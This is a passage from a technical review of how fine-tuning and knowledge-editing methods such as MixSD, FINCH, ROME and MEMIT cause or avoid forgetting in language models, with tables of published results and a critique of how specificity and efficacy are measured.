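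They tested general text as a remedy on three models with one to two billion weights. They kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added web text at synthetic-to-web ratios from 1:0.1 to 1:2. Even at 1:0.1, with web text making up 9 per cent of the data, the traces shrank considerably. At 1:2, the models' steered text was almost as different from the training documents as before fine-tuning, though some related words remained in Qwen3 1.7B's text.

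Belief in the implanted fact also weakened, most in Llama 3.2 1B, whose traces had already vanished at 1:0.1, and much less in the other two models. Fewer exposures can't be the cause, because the number of synthetic documents never changed. The extra text makes the run three times as long at 1:2. With the same computation, a trainer could instead make three passes over the synthetic documents at a third of the learning rate. The mixing experiments don't show whether this would leave a smaller trace than mixing at 1:2.

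The loss of belief may be mainly a problem for small models. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They counted how often the model brought up the fact where it didn't belong, for example by mentioning a particular drug when a user asked about careers in health policy. Adding one web document for each synthetic one made these intrusions less frequent and reduced belief only slightly.

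Slocum and colleagues reduced the mentions further by putting a short tag at the start of each synthetic document and excluding it from the loss. The model then learned to raise the subject after the tag, and was less inclined to raise it elsewhere. They also tried a KL penalty on the web text with a small Qwen3 model. The penalty reduced the mentions while weakening belief only slightly, but this required a coefficient of 100 to 1,000, compared with the 10 that Marek and colleagues used for mathematics. It was still less effective than the tag.

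Training on 8,000 synthetic documents instead of 40,000 also made the model mention the fact less, but it weakened the model's belief in the fact. When Slocum and colleagues kept the 8,000 documents and added more and more web text, the traces in the activations shrank and the belief remained, but training took much longer.

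## Whether the learning rate or the wording of the training text causes the forgetting

In nearly all the experiments so far, someone other than the model wrote the text that states the new facts. *MIXSD* (2026) attributes much of the forgetting to this. Even a sentence that states a simple fact can contain phrasing and formatting that the model would rarely produce, and training pushes the model to imitate all of it.

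Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, attribute the forgetting to the training settings. They argue that researchers choose the learning rate and batch size that score best on the new material, then treat the resulting damage as a property of fine-tuning. If they are right, a trainer should lower the learning rate and can keep the training text, which would need rewriting if the wording were at fault.

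### Training text in the model's own words

MixSD (mixed contextual self-distillation) uses a frozen copy of the model to write the training text. The copy predicts each token twice, once with the question and the correct answer in its prompt (the expert prediction) and once with only the question (the naive prediction). MixSD adds the naive token to the text with probability λ, called the mixing rate, and the expert token otherwise. Both predictions of the next token then continue from this same text. The model trains on the finished text with the ordinary loss and only the question in its prompt.

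Suppose the question is who governs Maryland. Both predictions probably begin "The governor of Maryland is", so it doesn't matter which one supplies those tokens. At the name, the expert prediction is "Wes" and the naive one is "Larry". With λ = 0.3, the next token is "Wes" seven times in ten. If the text names Hogan, a rule-based check rejects it and the copy generates another, up to ten times. Examples that never pass are left out.

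The researchers tested this on invented people, places and organisations. They measured general capability as the average of three mathematics tests, HumanEval and MMLU. The table gives the percentage of facts learned, then general capability.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 72.2 | 0 / 56.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100 / 46.1 | 99 / 14.3 |
| MixSD, λ = 0 | 100 / 66.7 | 96 / 8.6 |
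| MixSD, λ = 0.3 | 99 / 70.0 | 100 / 39.9 |
| MixSD, λ = 0.5 | 97 / 72.4 | 97 / 40.3 |
| MixSD, λ = 0.7 | 73 / 70.8 | 71 / 36.1 |

With λ = 0.5, Qwen3-8B kept all of its general capability and learned three points less. Most of the recovery came from using the model's own wording, since λ = 0 restored 21 of the 26 lost points. Familiar wording is evidently not enough to protect a small model. On Qwen3-1.7B, λ = 0 did more damage than ordinary fine-tuning, and even λ = 0.5 lost 16 points. With a larger set of invented facts, the small model's capability fell to 20.7 at λ = 0.5 and to 0.5 after ordinary fine-tuning.

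Much of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning was to the way the model answers. Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, fell from 91.8 to 29.3, while its MMLU score fell only from 73.1 to 67.4. Of the wrong MMLU answers that Qwen3-1.7B gave after training on the larger set, about half named an invented person or place from the training data, and nearly all the rest were short answers without any reasoning. Only 0.4 per cent were ordinary reasoning errors. In another run, the model answered an arithmetic question with "Ormavel Valley".

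MixSD barely reduces the number of unlikely tokens. In the training text for Qwen3-8B, the original answers contain 1,027 tokens that the model gives a probability below 0.034 per cent, and the λ = 0.5 version contains 1,000. Their share falls from 41.7 to 3.5 per cent because the new text is more than eleven times as long. If the loss averages over tokens, each unlikely token counts for much less, and the likely tokens around it work rather like the self-generated replay that Marek and colleagues used. A run that kept the original answers and added the same amount of the model's own writing would show how much the wording contributes.

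Short training answers can't be the whole explanation, though. The researchers also taught the models invented arithmetic operations, with training answers that spelled out every step. Ordinary fine-tuning still lowered Qwen3-8B's capability to 53.5, while MixSD with λ = 0.3 taught the operations slightly better and left capability at 66.6.

### MixSD and MEMIT on edits

Adding an invented fact is in one respect easier than changing a real one, because there is no old answer to replace. The researchers therefore also made 100 edits from MQuAKE, a dataset of changes to real facts. Each cell gives efficacy, then general capability.

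| 100 MQuAKE edits | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 10 / 56.5 | 16 / 82.7 | 19 / 72.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100 / 7.8 | 100 / 35.3 | 100 / 39.4 |
| MEMIT | 60 / 55.1 | 53 / 81.6 | 70 / 71.4 |
| MixSD, λ = 0.3 | 97 / 17.6 | 97 / 76.0 | 99 / 70.0 |

MEMIT preserved capability almost completely but made only 53 to 70 per cent of the edits. The researchers suggest that its changes interfere with one another when several edits concern the same person or place. They ran it with default settings, so tuning might have helped.

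MixSD's good results on the two larger models come mainly from the mathematics and code tests. On MMLU, the only one of the five tests that measures general knowledge, Qwen3-4B scored 77.6 before the edit, 61.3 after ordinary fine-tuning and 56.0 after MixSD. The experiment has no neighbourhood prompts either, so it shows that MixSD protects reasoning during an edit but doesn't test whether it protects similar facts.

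### How the baseline got its learning rate

For every run, the researchers tried six learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.0001 and kept the one with the best validation performance. They then took the earliest checkpoint at which training performance had converged. They don't mention using any measure of general capability to make either choice, so nothing indicates that they tuned the ordinary fine-tuning baseline for retention. They would have rejected a learning rate that gave slightly worse validation performance but preserved general capability much better.

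MixSD went through the same selection, but the comparison is still unfair if a high learning rate harms ordinary fine-tuning more. The two methods also didn't always learn the same amount. On SimpleQA, a set of real factual questions, Qwen3-8B learned 16.8 per cent of the answers with ordinary fine-tuning, and its capability was 30.4. With MixSD at λ = 0.5, it learned 9.3 per cent, and its capability was 70.0. Some of that difference in capability must come from having learned less.

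### Choosing settings for retention

Joshi and colleagues revisited published comparisons in which ordinary fine-tuning had caused a lot of forgetting. In one of them, Qwen2.5-7B is trained on ToolUse, a task in which it learns to choose software tools and fill in their arguments. Its earlier ability is measured by its average score on six general tests.

| ToolUse | New task | Earlier ability |
|---|---|---|
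| Before training | 41.24 | 64.97 |
| Rate 0.00005, batches of 64 | 67.35 | 54.26 |
| Rate 0.00001, batches of 16 | 66.32 | 63.54 |

With the lower learning rate and smaller batch, the model scored 1.03 points lower on the new task, ToolUse, but kept 9.27 points more of its earlier ability. The ToolUse test has 97 questions, so 1.03 points is a single question. Choosing settings by the ToolUse score alone would therefore have favored the settings that caused more forgetting, for the sake of one more correct answer.

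In another published comparison, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on MMLU questions. With a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 128, the model gained 9.3 points on MMLU and lost 33.0 points on other tests. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 16, it gained 12.1 points on MMLU and lost none on the other tests.

All the runs lasted two epochs, so the gentler ones, which used smaller batches, took more steps. In the ToolUse case, the learning rate was a fifth of the original and there were four times as many steps, so the product of the two was 80 per cent of the original. In the Llama case, it was 160 per cent. Many small steps did far less damage than fewer large ones, although they could have moved the weights about as far. The simplified valley picture predicts no such difference, because in it the damage depends only on the total distance the weights move.

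Joshi and colleagues propose two rules for choosing settings:

- add the gain on the new task to the change in earlier ability, and take the settings with the highest sum;
- fix a forgetting budget, such as two points, and take the settings that learn most without exceeding it.

On a set of chemistry questions, choosing by the new task alone gained 2.2 more points on that task than the first rule did, but lost 7.1 more points of earlier ability. The first rule weights a point of learning and a point of retention equally, as Zhu and colleagues' plain average does, and has the same weakness when one matters more than the other. A damage budget is easier to justify for edits, since a user can usually say how much damage is tolerable.

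Testing every setting on many abilities takes a lot of compute. Joshi and colleagues found that testing on three of their nine categories of earlier ability (general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests) led to the same choices as testing on all nine. They also describe a search that starts with the smallest batch and moves to lower learning rates whenever forgetting exceeds two points. With this search, they tested four combinations instead of 21 and found the best settings for two of three tasks.

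### What distance and direction fail to predict

Joshi and colleagues also looked for a warning sign of forgetting that doesn't require testing the model's earlier abilities. They used several measures of how far the weights had moved, and found no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that didn't. *MIXSD* similarly reports a correlation of only 0.02 to 0.34 between the squared distance the weights moved and the capability lost, across about 40 checkpoints for each model size.

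A tight enough limit on how far the weights can move must limit forgetting, since a model whose weights don't change forgets nothing. But among runs that learn the new material well, how far the weights move seems to be a poor predictor of how much the model forgets.

The MixSD paper concludes that the direction of training matters more. It estimated how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight, then divided the average sensitivity along the direction of training by the average along a random direction. This ratio correlated with lost capability at 0.56 to 0.82. The sensitivity estimates used examples from the same five tests that measured the lost capability, which may have inflated the correlation.

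For Qwen3-8B and the invented facts, the valley formula wrongly predicts slightly more damage from MixSD than from ordinary fine-tuning, even though it accounts for both distance and direction by multiplying squared distance by curvature along the path. The published figures give 86.5 × 0.92 ≈ 80 for MixSD at λ = 0.5 and 61.9 × 1.16 ≈ 72 for ordinary fine-tuning, but capability fell by 26 points after ordinary fine-tuning and not at all after MixSD. The sensitivity estimate is crude, with one number per weight. The formula also describes small changes near a minimum, so it may not apply to a model that has switched to giving answers without reasoning.

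### Self-distillation after tuning

If poor settings cause most of the forgetting, methods designed to prevent it should lose their advantage once all methods are properly tuned. Joshi and colleagues tested this with self-distillation fine-tuning. In this method, the model being trained writes an answer, and a slowly updated copy that has also seen the correct answer supplies target probabilities for each token. The model therefore trains on text it has just written.

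The table uses the first selection rule and gives points gained on the new task, then points of earlier ability lost.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Chemistry | ToolUse | Bar exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6 / 1.4 | 28.5 / 2.8 | 23.3 / 9.9 |
| Self-distillation | 37.0 / 3.2 | 28.5 / 2.1 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning was competitive with self-distillation on chemistry and ToolUse. On the bar exam, a set of multiple-choice questions about law, self-distillation taught the model more and caused about half as much forgetting. When forgetting was limited to three points, self-distillation gained 18.5 points on the exam, compared with 7.3 for ordinary fine-tuning.

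Self-distillation was also more robust to a badly chosen learning rate. A wider range of rates separated mild from catastrophic forgetting, and losses beyond that range were less severe. The rate still had to be chosen with retention in mind, because the best rate for the new task could also reduce earlier ability by several points.

An independent comparison, *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to ordinary fine-tuning. It covered 1,200 self-distillation runs on two models and a wider range of learning rates for ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning learned the most on most tasks, but most self-distillation settings retained more at the same level of learning.

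Like an edit, two of their five tasks contradict something the model already does. One teaches base-nine arithmetic without identifying the base, and the other rotates the points of the compass. On these tasks, the model learned much more from text written with access to the answer than from text it generated without that access, and retention hardly changed. This is encouraging for MixSD, whose text comes mostly from predictions made with access to the answer, because a model that assigns a high probability to the old answer will seldom generate the new one unprompted.

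None of Joshi and colleagues' three tasks involves implanting new facts, and none of their tests covers the neighbours of a fact. A model may already partly have a skill, so a small change is enough to bring it out, but it has to store the name of a governor it has never seen. The bar exam is probably the closest of the three to learning facts, because many of its test questions reword training questions and memory helps. It is also the task on which ordinary fine-tuning had its largest loss after careful tuning.

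### A bound that depends on both

The limit on forgetting derived in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* offers a way to connect the two explanations. In full, for a single step with learning rate η on a batch whose loss is L, it is

rise in loss on old text ≤ C₁ × η × √L + C₂ × η² × L

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. The proof assumes that the inputs and weights stay within fixed limits and that the network's functions are smooth.

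The probability of an old answer can change only as fast as the weights move, and a plain gradient step moves them by the learning rate η times the length of the gradient. That length depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the target, summed over all tokens. Pinsker's inequality limits this gap to √(2L), where L is the loss on the right token. If the model gives the right token a probability of 50 per cent, the gap is 1 and the limit is 1.18. At 0.1 per cent, the gap is almost 2 and the limit is 3.7. Because the gap can never exceed 2, the bound overstates how much forgetting the most unlikely tokens can cause.

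The learning rate and the wording of the training text could both contribute to the forgetting. Unfamiliar text has a high loss, so each step on it can cause more forgetting at the same learning rate. A trainer can offset this by lowering the rate or by rewording the text to make it more familiar to the model. In the main term for forgetting, cutting the loss to a quarter has the same effect as halving the learning rate.

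The two remedies have different effects over a whole run, however. Halving the rate may double the number of steps needed, in which case the main terms add up to the same total as before and only the second term shrinks. More familiar text reduces both terms without necessarily lengthening the run. Joshi and colleagues found that many small steps did much less damage than a few large ones, which would fit a large second term. But the bound is only an upper limit, and it may not hold under Adam.

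### Loss-adaptive rates on invented authors

FINCH, the schedule built on this bound, divides a base learning rate by the square root of the recent average loss and caps the result at 0.00005. The researchers tested it on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The table gives accuracy on reworded multiple-choice questions about these authors, then the average change in score on four general tests.

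| TOFU | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5 / 0 | 52.8 / 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, rate chosen for learning | 83.5 / −9.6 | 83.3 / −9.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, low rate chosen for retention | 65.8 / −1.5 | 69.5 / −1.4 |
| No training on unlikely tokens | 53.8 / +0.6 | 50.8 / −3.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3 / +0.1 | 84.3 / −1.2 |

For the low-rate row, the researchers used the highest learning rate that kept average forgetting under two points, which is close to Joshi and colleagues' budget rule. Lowering the rate led to one fewer correct answer on ToolUse, but here it made Qwen3-4B miss 18 of the 30 points it could have gained. Choosing a constant learning rate to limit forgetting seems to work much less well for facts than for skills, although no run lasted more than five epochs and those with lower rates may not have finished learning.

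The row without unlikely tokens comes from a method that drops any token whose loss is above a threshold. On Qwen3-4B, this stopped the model from forgetting but also from learning the new facts, presumably because the unlikely tokens are the ones that state them. MixSD avoids this by keeping nearly all of the unlikely tokens.

FINCH is the best evidence that the learning rate matters for facts. It changed only the rate, keeping the text and the loss the same, and Qwen3-4B learned as much as with ordinary fine-tuning, with no average drop on the general tests. On TruthfulQA it lost 2.6 points, compared with 13.9 for ordinary fine-tuning. Testing a schedule that raises the rate at the same pace regardless of the loss would show whether the loss has to control the rate or a slow start is enough. The general tests also provide little evidence about specificity among similar facts.

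### A lower rate that improved both scores

A lower learning rate doesn't always reduce how much the model learns. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B in runs of 64 steps on 1,024 examples of C-STANCE, a classification task with three possible answers. Retention here is the percentage of previously correct answers on four other tasks that stayed correct.

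| Learning rate | Gain on new task | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | +12.0 | 97.0 |
| 0.0000003 | +3.3 | 94.7 |
| 0.000001 | +10.5 | 89.6 |
| 0.000003 | +9.7 | 82.2 |
| 0.00001 | −2.1 | 32.9 |

The lowest learning rate did better than 0.000003 on both measures. Retention fell steadily as the rate rose, but learning followed no clear pattern. Cho and colleagues used only two seeds per rate, and the published error at 0.0000003 implies that one run gained about eight points while the other lost about two. With so much variation between runs, the order of the three largest gains may be due to chance.

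The result is probably weak evidence about how models learn new facts. In 64 steps at a learning rate of 0.0000001, Adam could move a weight by only about 0.000006. A twelve-point gain from such a small change more likely comes from the model learning how to use the three labels than from it storing new knowledge. In Öncel and colleagues' sweep, knowledge of new events was best at a learning rate 300 times higher.

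### Held-out facts after tuning

Kaplan and colleagues come closest to testing a tuned learning rate on real facts. They chose 0.00005 by weighing how fast the model learned unknown facts against how many known ones it began to get wrong. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model still lost about 15 points on held-out facts. Their penalty on changed predictions prevented most of that loss without rewriting the text.

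Their experiment with invented places counts against the view that unfamiliar wording causes the damage. Random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb42" are far less likely strings than the plausible names, yet training on them did much less harm. Unfamiliar text may explain why a model stops reasoning or following instructions, but similarity better explains why it loses facts.

O'Neill and colleagues also taught their twenty invented facts by distillation. After distillation on text prepared in advance, the model answered 13 per cent of questions about the earlier facts correctly. Distillation on text that the model wrote during training raised this to 27 or 31 per cent, depending on how the loss compared the two sets of probabilities. This directly supports training a model on its own words when teaching it facts. But training on varied examples raised the score further, to 46 per cent, so variety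 in the training text may matter more than whether the model would have written it.

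## Whether different tests of specificity measure the same damage

When Jeong and colleagues reran LocFT-BF on ZsRE, the edited model kept its general capability, but about half of its predictions on unrelated questions changed. The same training run therefore passed one test of specificity and failed another. Some of the dispute over training mix and learning rate may arise because the two sides often used different tests.

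The four kinds of test check a model's answers about closely related facts, its answers about random facts, the quality of the text it generates, and its general capability.

### Closely related facts

A fact can be close to an edit because it shares the edit's relation or its subject. COUNTERFACT's neighbourhood prompts cover only facts that share the relation. After an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location to New York, the prompts test the Louvre's location but not the Eiffel Tower's colour.

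Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*. They used ROME to make 1,683 edits to GPT-J, each on a fresh copy of the model, and scored the questions using COUNTERFACT's method. They had GPT-4 remove questions whose answers might legitimately change with the edit, such as one about a person's birthplace after an edit to their citizenship.

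| GPT-J | Unedited | After ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 20.9 | 99.9 |
| Same relation, other subject | 82.4 | 80.3 |
| Same relation, edited sentence in front | 62.0 | 30.4 |
| Same subject, other relation | 79.7 | 11.9 |
| PIQA (everyday reasoning) | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| Fluency | 622.0 | 620.6 |

ROME appears to do almost no damage when tested on neighbourhood prompts, PIQA and fluency. But on other questions about the edited subject, the model gave the edited answer an average probability of 48.4 per cent and the right answer 3.3 per cent. It tended to complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with "New York".

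The cause seems to be over-attention. Attention determines how much each earlier word contributes to a language model's next prediction, and the edited model gave the edited subject too much weight. The edited answer became more probable as attention shifted further, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.62 on the two tests that ROME failed. Restoring the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers cut the edited answer's probability by 54 per cent on one test and 90 per cent on the other. Wang and colleagues then penalised excess attention during editing, which raised the same-subject score from 11.9 to 27.8 but lowered generalisation by three points.

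They didn't test plain fine-tuning, but Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) did in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*. Their benchmark, EVOKE, measures the probability of the edited answer on questions to which it is the wrong answer. If the edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, the model is asked when Microsoft was founded, who founded Amazon, and which university Microsoft's founder attended. The table gives the average of this probability in per cent, so lower is better.

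| GPT-2 XL | Same subject | Same relation | Two-step question | Edited sentence in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 2.8 | 12.0 | 4.6 | 23.0 |
| Bounded fine-tuning | 0.6 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 12.9 |
| ROME | 35.4 | 1.0 | 23.3 | 45.0 |
| MEMIT | 22.7 | 0.9 | 16.8 | 32.2 |

Fine-tuning mostly spread the new answer to other subjects with the same relation, while ROME spread it to other questions about the same subject. The same reversal appears in how often the right answer was more probable than the edited one. On same-subject questions, this happened in 51 per cent of cases after fine-tuning and 22 per cent after ROME, but on same-relation questions the figures were 41 and 77 per cent. ROME's large lead in specificity on COUNTERFACT therefore depends partly on which neighbours that dataset includes.

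Bounded fine-tuning has the lowest figures of the four methods in every column except same relation, where ROME and MEMIT do better. But it also learned less. On reworded prompts, it made the new answer more probable than the old one in 46 per cent of cases, compared with 86 per cent for plain fine-tuning.

EVOKE also shows a gap in the usual training mix. Zhang and colleagues found that giving MEMIT other facts about the edited subject, such as where Microsoft has its headquarters, reduced all four kinds of misplaced answer, while giving it rewordings of the edit made all four worse. Random facts from COUNTERFACT would seldom be about the edited subject, because the dataset's 21,919 records cover 20,391 different subjects. Gangadhar and Stratos drew their unrelated facts from that dataset, and their specificity test had no questions about the edited subject that would have exposed the problem.

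### Random facts

Random questions can detect widespread damage to a model's knowledge, but they rarely include the facts nearest to an edit. This omission matters more for fine-tuning than for other editing methods.

In *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025) edited two models with passages of free text instead of single facts. They tested specificity on related Wikipedia passages, random passages and short unrelated facts, and scored how close in meaning the edited model's output was to the unedited model's. A score of 100 means no change. Their fine-tuning method trained one matrix in one layer for 25 steps at a learning rate of 0.0005.

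Fine-tuning scored 4.6 to 7.0 points lower on related passages than on random ones in all four combinations of two models and two datasets. For the other six methods, the difference was never more than 3.2 points. A test on random passages alone would therefore have made fine-tuning look less damaging. The published breakdown has errors, since fine-tuning's scores by passage type mostly don't average to its overall scores. In the one case where they do, Qwen2.5-7B on the dataset AKEW, the difference is 7.0 points.

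Random questions also often have a reference answer that the model didn't give even before editing. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, asked unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 of ZsRE's specificity questions. Its answer agreed with the dataset's on only 33 per cent of them. Even on those, the model's most probable tokens matched the whole reference answer in only 0.5 per cent of cases, because it might write "MIT" where the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". When the score is this low before editing, it can hardly fall further, even if the edit does a lot of damage.

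COUNTERFACT's test, which compares two candidate answers, is too lenient. After an edit, a model that places the Louvre in Rome still passes if it ranks Paris above New York. Liu and colleagues propose comparing the edited model's predictions at the end of each question with the original model's, which requires no reference answer. They varied the strength of the protection built into several editors and found that this comparison tracked that strength much more closely than the usual scores did.

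### Text quality and general capability

Fluency scores detect repetition and collapse, including the loss of fluency that Gangadhar and Stratos caused with their mixed data, but they don't detect fluent text about the wrong subject. For example, after Wang and colleagues edited GPT-J to change the baseball outfielder DeWayne Wise's position to forward, the model wrote a mostly readable biography of a Polish player from Sosnowiec.

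Two measures of text quality can also give conflicting results. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. ROME left GPT-J's fluency almost unchanged but raised its perplexity from 44.1 to 68.0.

General capability tests detect severe damage. For example, MMLU scores were near guessing level in Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' runs at high learning rates. These tests are much less useful after a single edit. Xiong and colleagues compared the change in MMLU with their own specificity score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the dataset UnKEBench. UnKE and AnyEdit are editors designed for long text, and AlphaEdit is related to MEMIT.

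| Method | Change in MMLU | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.20 | 81.1 |
| MEMIT | −0.22 | 83.2 |
| AlphaEdit | −0.40 | 84.7 |
| ROME | −0.52 | 78.5 |
| UnKE | −0.90 | 82.3 |
| AdaLoRA | −1.26 | 85.8 |
| AnyEdit | −1.62 | 86.2 |

Fine-tuning did the least damage on MMLU and the second most on specificity, while AnyEdit did the most on MMLU and the least on specificity. The rank correlation between the two measures is −0.61. However, all seven methods are within 1.5 points of one another on MMLU, and each edit was tested on only a few MMLU questions. If the breakdown by passage type is right and the overall scores are wrong, fine-tuning and AdaLoRA would both score about 77.7 on specificity, below every other method.

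On AKEW, though, the two rankings largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.82, and fine-tuning came third on both. MMLU is therefore an unreliable guide to specificity after one edit, but not a consistently misleading one.

On UnKEBench, fine-tuning had lower specificity but learned the new text better. Its answers to reworded questions scored 99.1 for similarity to the new text, compared with 91.9 for AnyEdit. AlphaEdit's good specificity is less impressive because it scored only 73.8 on the original questions, where the unedited model already scored 63.2.

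### Supplied words and free writing

Many editing papers test the model with teacher forcing. At each position in the answer, the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens and checks only the next one. This hides errors, because the correct token replaces each wrong one before it can lead to another error. It also fixes the length of the answer, so anything the model would have added after that is not scored.

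*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model edited to answer "BC Jean and Toby Gad" when asked who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy". On its own, the edited model writes "Beyoncé is the writer", which is wrong. When the test supplies the correct earlier words, the model gets "Jean", "Toby" and "Gad" right and scores three out of five.

Their alternative, WILD (Without Intervention, Live Decoding), puts task instructions before the question, lets the model write until it stops, and has another language model judge the answer. They tested six editing methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, using questions it had answered wrongly before the edit. Average efficacy was 38.5 per cent, compared with the 96.8 per cent they give for earlier reports. Fine-tuning scored highest, at 61.1 per cent.

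They also changed the test one part at a time, using 3,000 single edits to Llama-3-8B. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct words supplied, share of tokens right | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| Task instructions added | 93.7 | 93.0 |
| Model writes its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Judge marks the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 |

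Fine-tuning starts slightly ahead of ROME and ends slightly behind. The largest drop comes from letting the model generate text until it stops on its own. Some edited models gave the right answer, then kept repeating it or contradicted it.

Supplying the correct earlier words of an answer can also inflate specificity. After Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on 1,000 edits in succession, its specificity was 42.0 per cent with those words supplied and 7.2 per cent under WILD. Liu and colleagues give one reason: "Institute of Technology" is easy to predict after "Massachusetts", whatever the question. With the earlier words supplied, unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 40.6 per cent of tokens right on the ZsRE questions where it agreed with the dataset and 37.6 per cent on those where it didn't, so the score barely depends on the model's knowledge.

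Tests that use free-form text need a reliable way to mark the answers. One common method is to search the text for the expected string. Pohl et al. (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, checked this method by hand and found that it tends to accept wrong answers.

Papers still use different tests. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* uses WILD for efficacy and generalisation, so answer words supplied during the test can't explain its near-perfect efficacy. *MuEdit*, from November 2026, still measures locality by whether the most probable answer is the expected one. It also uses "specificity" for what other papers call efficacy, so a reader comparing its tables with theirs could mistake successful edits for a lack of side effects.

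### How the summary score can reverse a ranking

*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* reports scores for two kinds of breadth-first fine-tuning on Llama-3-8B with 1,000 ZsRE edits. FT-M reached 99.7 for efficacy, 91.8 for generalisation and 39.3 for general capability. AdaLoRA reached 90.5, 69.7 and 49.9. FT-M has the higher plain average:

- FT-M: (99.7 + 91.8 + 39.3) ÷ 3 = 76.9
- AdaLoRA: (90.5 + 69.7 + 49.9) ÷ 3 = 70.0

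The harmonic mean favours AdaLoRA, because FT-M's low capability score counts for more:

- FT-M: 3 ÷ (1/99.7 + 1/91.8 + 1/39.3) = 64.7
- AdaLoRA: 3 ÷ (1/90.5 + 1/69.7 + 1/49.9) = 66.0

But the unedited model's capability score was only 57.3, so no method could be expected to score near 100. FT-M kept 68.6 per cent of that starting score and AdaLoRA kept 87.1 per cent. Using these percentages instead of the raw scores gives harmonic means of 84.5 for FT-M and 81.4 for AdaLoRA, which puts FT-M ahead again. The models are the same in all three calculations. Whichever average is used, FT-M is the better choice for a user who needs the new facts to survive rewording, and AdaLoRA is better for one who cares more about the model's other abilities.

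### What a fair comparison would report

A fair test of two training mixes would involve training a model on each at several learning rates and saving it at several points during training. Plotting specificity against efficacy for every saved model gives a curve for each mix and rate. Wang and colleagues did something similar for ROME on 500 edits, with six learning rates from 0.05 to 0.4 and, separately, six numbers of steps from 7 to 120. Their attention penalty gave a better trade-off than any of these settings, which a comparison at one learning rate could not have shown. In ROME, these settings control the search for the new output vector, so their values don't carry over to fine-tuning.

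Specificity should be compared at the same efficacy, and preferably at the same generalisation. Otherwise, a method that learns nothing can score highest. In Yang and colleagues' tests under WILD, the editor GRACE had a specificity of 100 per cent but an efficacy of 2.2 per cent after 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. If a method never reaches the chosen efficacy, the comparison should report that instead of its specificity.

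The specificity tests should include other facts about the edited subject, the same relation with other subjects, random facts, freely written text and general capability. Each test needs its own score, compared with the unedited model's. For the factual questions, the best reference is the unedited model's answers, because the model may not have given the dataset's answers even before the edit.

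The number of edits a test makes together also has to match the intended use. Pohl et al. found that changing this number can change how editors rank, even on general language tests. On AKEW, Xiong and colleagues found that AnyEdit's average over efficacy, generalisation and specificity was higher than UnKE's for single edits (80.7 against 79.2) but lower for 50 edits at a time (68.7 against 76.8).

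Every score also needs a measure of uncertainty. Wang and colleagues report a same-subject score of 11.9 for ROME, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.7 points either way, based on 1,683 edits. With 100 edits, the interval would be about four times as wide. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a difference of a point or two means little. Such intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for chance differences between training runs, so each setting needs several runs with different random seeds. The learning rate and number of steps should be chosen on a separate set of edits, because picking the best of many settings on the final test makes any method look slightly better than it is.
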